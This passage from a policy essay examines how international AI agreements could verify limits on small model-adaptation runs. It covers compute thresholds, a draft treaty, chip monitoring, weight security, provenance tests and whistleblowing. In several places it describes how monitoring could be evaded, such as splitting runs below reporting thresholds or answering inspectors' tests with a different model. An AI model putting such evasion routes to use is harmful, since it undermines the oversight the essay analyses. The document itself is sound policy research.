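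Financial monitoring is also expensive enough that the US government has been cutting it back. In its review of fiscal 2025, FinCEN claims $10 billion in savings from deregulation, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*. Much of that probably comes from its 2025 decision to stop requiring American companies to report their owners, information a cloud company would need to find out who is behind a customer.

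## What could an agreement verify when the runs are this small?

A national regulator can accept missing many prohibited runs if it deters others. Governments that limit AI by agreement need more, because each wants evidence that the others aren't cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that holds back alone may weaken its AI industry and still face the same hazards from other countries' systems.

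An agreement could exempt small adaptation runs and limit only large-scale development, or it could lower the limits until few runs fall below them. It could also check what goes into a run or comes out of it, such as the original weights, the people involved or the finished weapon, rather than the run itself.

### Exempting small runs

Baker and colleagues exempt small runs. The smallest project they cover would use roughly 2,000 H100s for two months and perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 500 times as much as the cluster run and more than 70,000 times as much as the server run.

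Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, inspectors would first count the chips at computing sites, set aside chips and sites that couldn't support a large training run, and concentrate on the rest. This step would exclude most gaming cards and might exclude sites with only a few AI chips. Inspectors would not check the desktop run, and they might not check the server run if its eight chips were the only ones at the site.

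For larger sites, they suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. This would make it hard for many groups to train one large model together, while each could still answer users' questions. But 128 H100s could finish the cluster run in about 44 hours without exchanging anything with other chips, so the restriction wouldn't slow that run.

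The 1963 test-ban treaty is a precedent for such an exemption. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed underground tests, which were hard to detect. In 1996, after decades of progress in seismology, governments negotiated a ban that included underground tests, though it has never entered into force. An AI agreement could likewise start with what inspectors can check and expand later.

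Such an agreement could give credible assurance that nobody has secretly trained a new frontier model. It would also limit which models people could adapt in the future, provided developers kept the new models' weights private, but it would not restrict the adaptation of models that are already public.

Baker and colleagues list limits on military models among the rules that inspectors might verify, but note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Their methods could check a rule about 90 percent of a frontier model's training data but might not be able to check one about all of it, because training on the last few examples takes very little compute. Scher and Thiergart expect substantial danger to come from further training, or simply from using existing models, but they focused on large training runs partly because these are easier to discuss and check.

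### Lowering the limits

Treaty drafts with compute limits go back to at least 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set limits low enough to reach some adaptation runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop progress toward such systems until developers could build them safely. It has four main limits:

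- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it and get approval.
- Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility.

The separate limit for further training exists because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using those models but could prevent large modifications to them.

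Above 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $42,000 at the on-demand price, a developer would have to report its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The inspectors could therefore see what the training data contained, which power readings can't show.

The table applies these limits to the example runs. The last column is the cluster run done more slowly on 16 H100s.

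| | Desktop run | Server run | Cluster run | Cluster run on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 0.33 | 8 | 256 | 16 |
| Chip memory | 24 GB | 640 GB | 20 TB | 1,280 GB |
| Must the chips be in a monitored facility? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Share of the 10^22 reporting threshold | 0.005% | 0.4% | 60% | 60% |
| Duration | 1.3 hours | 5 hours | 22 hours | 15 days |

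None of the runs needs approval. The cluster run's 256 chips would have to be in a monitored facility, but even there the draft allows runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight. On 16 chips, the same run could take place anywhere, though the results would be worse because of the memory limit. Sixteen H100s can't hold a trillion-parameter model for full fine-tuning, so the team would have to use LoRA, and 20 billion tokens are about as much as rank-16 adapters on every expert could store.

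Someone could even use unmonitored chips to exceed the limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their 8-bit peak speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, which they consider too slow to be practical. But the same chips would reach 10^23 in 73 days, or in about eight months at 30 percent of their 16-bit peak speed. The draft's definition of a training run also doesn't say whether successive runs on the same model are counted together. Seventeen cluster runs, each building on the last, would use more than 10^23 FLOP without any of them reaching 10^22.

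A lower limit would close some of these gaps, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possibility. The server run uses exactly eight, so a rule for anything above eight would still miss it. Governments would have to monitor individual gaming cards to detect the desktop run. The memory limit might already affect small offices, because three Mac Studios with 512 GB each have more memory than 16 H100s, and the draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI.

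Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They chose a threshold of 16 partly because even smaller clusters would be harder still to find.

Better algorithms would make the problem worse. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, 16 H100s could do in two years what takes 144 today, and the limit would have to fall to fewer than two chips to keep the same level of control. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This raises the same detection problem, because Scher and colleagues concede that some forbidden research might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware.

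At best, the treaty would make large adaptations slow and risky for anyone who avoided the monitored facilities. It permits work on specific applications unless that work advances general abilities, so it would not stop people from adapting models for harmful purposes, and it isn't designed to.

### Enforcing limits this low

Enforcement would begin by giving each country 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit, move it into a declared facility if necessary and register it. Owners of small clusters could keep using their chips remotely after moving them to a larger data center. Officials could search for any remaining clusters through sales records, interviews with data-center technicians and police investigations.

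Baker and colleagues explain in an appendix that a limit on chip ownership is simpler to check than a limit on training, because inspectors only have to confirm that nobody has an undeclared cluster, without knowing what any chip is doing. That helps a great deal when the limit is thousands of chips, but when the limit is 16, finding the undeclared clusters is the hard part.

A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, which would need the consent of both the United States and China. The inspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and it could face at most 20 such inspections a year. The server run would be over long before inspectors arrived. They might still find the chips, but eight H100s would be legal.

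The draft's responses to violations start with diplomacy, trade sanctions and visa bans, but it allows cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. The presumption would cover a company that used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to adapt an open model to a new language. The draft requires any forceful action to be necessary and proportionate, which should protect the company, but rivals would be among the governments deciding what is proportionate.

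Baker and colleagues left small-scale compute out partly to avoid this kind of intrusion, and they see the limited scope as a possible safeguard against government overreach. Scher and colleagues reply to such concerns that danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. They also argue that governments have to act before a dangerous model exists, because afterward they would need to control its use as well as its training. This is a good argument for watching large base-model runs closely, but it gives little reason to monitor a 16-chip cluster that can legally download and adapt published models.

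### Guarding the original weights

An agreement could limit where a powerful model can be adapted, so that inspectors wouldn't have to search everywhere for small runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's weights in one or a few data centers and watching those closely. Anyone who wanted to adapt the model would have to do it there, where inspectors could see even a five-hour run.

Inspectors would have to confirm that no copy of the model had left the site. If the site's outgoing connection were limited to 10 megabits per second, sending out a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would take about 4.6 days at full capacity. The same connection could carry about 300,000 tokens of ordinary text a second, enough to serve many users. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a drive, though, or customers from using its answers for distillation.

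Baker and colleagues describe a technical version that encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them. It needs the developer's cooperation, the host government's consent and hardware that each side trusts. It isn't ready yet, and Scher and Thiergart note that protecting weights against the most capable governments could take many years.

Parties to an agreement could therefore promise to control adaptations of a particular closed model, but only once the model's security works. The example runs would escape this control if they started from models that anyone can download, and publishing a closed model's weights would permanently end control over its adaptations.

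### Identifying a model found in use

Inspectors who come across a model in use can test which base model it came from, because a fine-tuned model usually still resembles its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that needs no access to the weights. The tester sends questions to the model and its suspected parent, estimates how similar their answers are, and treats the two as unrelated unless the answers are more alike than chance would explain.

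Suppose unrelated models choose the same next word on half of 1,000 prompts, while the suspect and its possible parent agree on 70 percent. Chance would typically shift the 50 percent figure by only about 1.6 percentage points, so a 20-point difference would be very strong evidence that the two are related. In practice, models trained on similar text also resemble each other, which makes the comparison harder.

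*Stemma* (2026) tests how well such methods handle that. Its benchmark has seven families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and six variants, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled models. Three of the families come from Qwen, so a method has to distinguish models with similar designs and training but different origins. The models have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, a range that includes the desktop run's model but not the much larger ones in the server and cluster runs.

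The benchmark scores each method by how often it ranks a related pair above an unrelated one, but an inspector needs to know how many unrelated models the method would wrongly match at a fixed cutoff. With a false-match rate of 1 percent, comparing one suspect model with 1,000 possible parents would produce about ten wrong matches. A few strong matches could still narrow an investigation, and inspectors with the suspect model's weights could check them more thoroughly.

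A confirmed match shows which model was adapted, but not who adapted it, when, or with what data. Developers have built medical, legal and defense models on the same Mistral model, so a match to it does not by itself prove a violation. But if inspectors found a descendant of a civilian-only model in a military command system, the match and the location together would be strong evidence of one.

The inspectors would have to query the model, and many sensitive systems aren't public. Baker and colleagues also warn that a dishonest operator might recognize a test from its prompts or internet address and answer with a different model.

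Their appendix suggests an easier kind of rule, one that requires an action instead of forbidding one. For example, a government could be required to declare the base model of each system it presents for inspection, and inspectors could check the declaration with a provenance test. This could verify the base models of the systems a government chose to show, but it wouldn't reveal hidden systems.

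### Training data held by the state

Some military adaptations need data that only a government has, such as recordings from its own radars or the results of weapons tests. An agreement could forbid governments from giving such data to AI developers. The state holding the data would have to enforce the rule, perhaps by logging who copied each file, and let foreigners see the logs.

Governments are unlikely to agree to that, and the logs would be easy to evade. Baker and colleagues, comparing the resources that inspectors might count, note that training data takes up little physical space. The server run's training text is about 400 MB, small enough to fit on a phone, so nobody can verify that a government holds only one copy.

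Data controls would also miss adaptations based on public material, such as the military-doctrine model that Park and colleagues trained. A rule about state data could therefore rely only on each government's promise to comply, backed by its own secrecy laws. It would be most useful for data that is rare, hard to recreate and central to the forbidden use.

### People who know about the project

Whistleblowers can reveal things that sensors can't, including why someone trained a model. The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect them from retaliation, cancel any secrecy contract that stopped them from reporting, and offer asylum to them and their families. It also provides for interviews with researchers, but officials from a researcher's own country might be in the room, which would discourage frank answers.

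The chance of a leak depends on how many people know. If each of n people independently has a probability q of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking, a team of five has about a 5 percent chance of a leak, and a project with 300 people has about a 95 percent chance. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that methods based on personnel would work reliably for small deployments, which need few people. But using an adapted model in an army takes many more people than training it. People have to collect the data, test the system, install it and teach soldiers to use it, and any of them could report it.

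The Soviet biological weapons program shows how much the formula can overestimate the chance of detection. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and secretly expanded its program. Tens of thousands of people worked on it. Western governments suspected this, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but learned the program's full extent only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In a police state, q was clearly far below 1 percent, and people's decisions weren't independent.

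Tracking researchers works better for frontier development than for adaptation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which intelligence agencies could plausibly follow. Millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and many of them could do the server run. An agreement could promise whistleblowers a safe way to report violations and punish governments that retaliate, but it couldn't treat a lack of reports as evidence of compliance.

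### Published papers and purchase records

In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper that six Chinese researchers had published that June. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had used about 100,000 military dialogue records to adapt an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company called the adaptation unauthorized, but it had already published the weights.

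If each record had 1,000 tokens and the team trained on them once, the run took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or seven hours on one H100, which is a fifth of the server run. No compute monitor had publicly reported it, and neither of the treaty approaches above would have flagged a run of that size. Reuters learned of it from the researchers' own paper, which gave the base model, the kind of data and the military purpose.

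The paper didn't report whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, so it was evidence only of research. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could respond to such ambiguous evidence by first asking for an explanation, then investigating the particular organization, and requesting more intrusive access only if doubts remained. That sequence suits published papers because they name the people to ask.

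Purchase records can show what a military is buying. CSET, the Georgetown research center, studied nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020. The researchers used notices that China had chosen to publish and needed no other cooperation from it. The study predates the widespread adaptation of language models, but an analyst could look for adaptation projects in the same way.

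Open documents are easy to search and reveal a run's purpose, but they are available only because someone chose to publish them. Researchers publish to get credit, companies to attract customers, and procurement offices to solicit bids. A government that expects a penalty can tell them all to stop, and analysts would then lose evidence about permitted projects too. An agreement could require governments to publish military AI contracts, and analysts could check for gaps, but this would not uncover secret purchases.

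### The fielded weapon or system

A rule can apply to how a weapon is used, regardless of which model it contains or how much training that model had. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons prohibits the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Scher and colleagues point out that the protocol doesn't try to prevent anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. They consider this approach too weak for superintelligence, where a single failure could be fatal, but it could suit a rule against, for example, weapons that select human targets without a person's approval.

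Inspectors could test a weapon's behavior if its owner let them, but the owner could change the software after they left. Replacing a LoRA add-on means copying a file of perhaps a few hundred megabytes, so passing an inspection would show only what the weapon did that day. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and later check that the installed software still matched it, but they would need repeated access to the weapon.

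In a war, the other side may get access without permission. Investigators have examined Russian missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine and traced many of the electronic parts to their manufacturers. If a recovered drone ran a language model onboard, investigators could test which model it was derived from, unless the weights were encrypted or erased. A drone that got its instructions from a remote server would contain no model to test.

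This evidence comes late, often after the harm, and it mostly concerns weapons that leave a country's control. Outsiders might never see a system that analyzes intelligence at headquarters. An agreement about use could promise consequences for visible violations, and it would apply equally to the desktop, server and cluster runs.

### Rules that nobody can check

Governments sometimes adopt rules that they can't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, only voluntary exchanges of information and review conferences every five years. The Soviet biological weapons program shows how badly such a rule can fail. But Moscow had signed the treaty, so when Pasechnik defected and described the program, Britain and the United States had a legal basis for pressing the Soviet government about it. Governments today don't openly claim a right to biological weapons.

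A ban on certain adaptations could similarly give engineers a reason to refuse the work and whistleblowers a violation to report. Model developers could write the ban into their licenses, and hosted services could cite it when rejecting customers. Scher and colleagues expect most AI researchers to want to stay within the law and keep respectable jobs, so making a kind of work unacceptable would discourage many of them even without inspections. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary limits on risky genetic experiments, as evidence that scientists can accept such restrictions.

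The danger of an unverified ban is that only the honest side complies. That matters less if cheating brings little military advantage, or if governments have their own reasons to avoid the banned use, such as the risk that an unreliable weapon will hit their own troops. But if a secretly adapted model could decide a battle, the ban could leave a government worse off than having no agreement, especially if its leaders took the other side's signature as evidence of compliance and stopped preparing for cheating.
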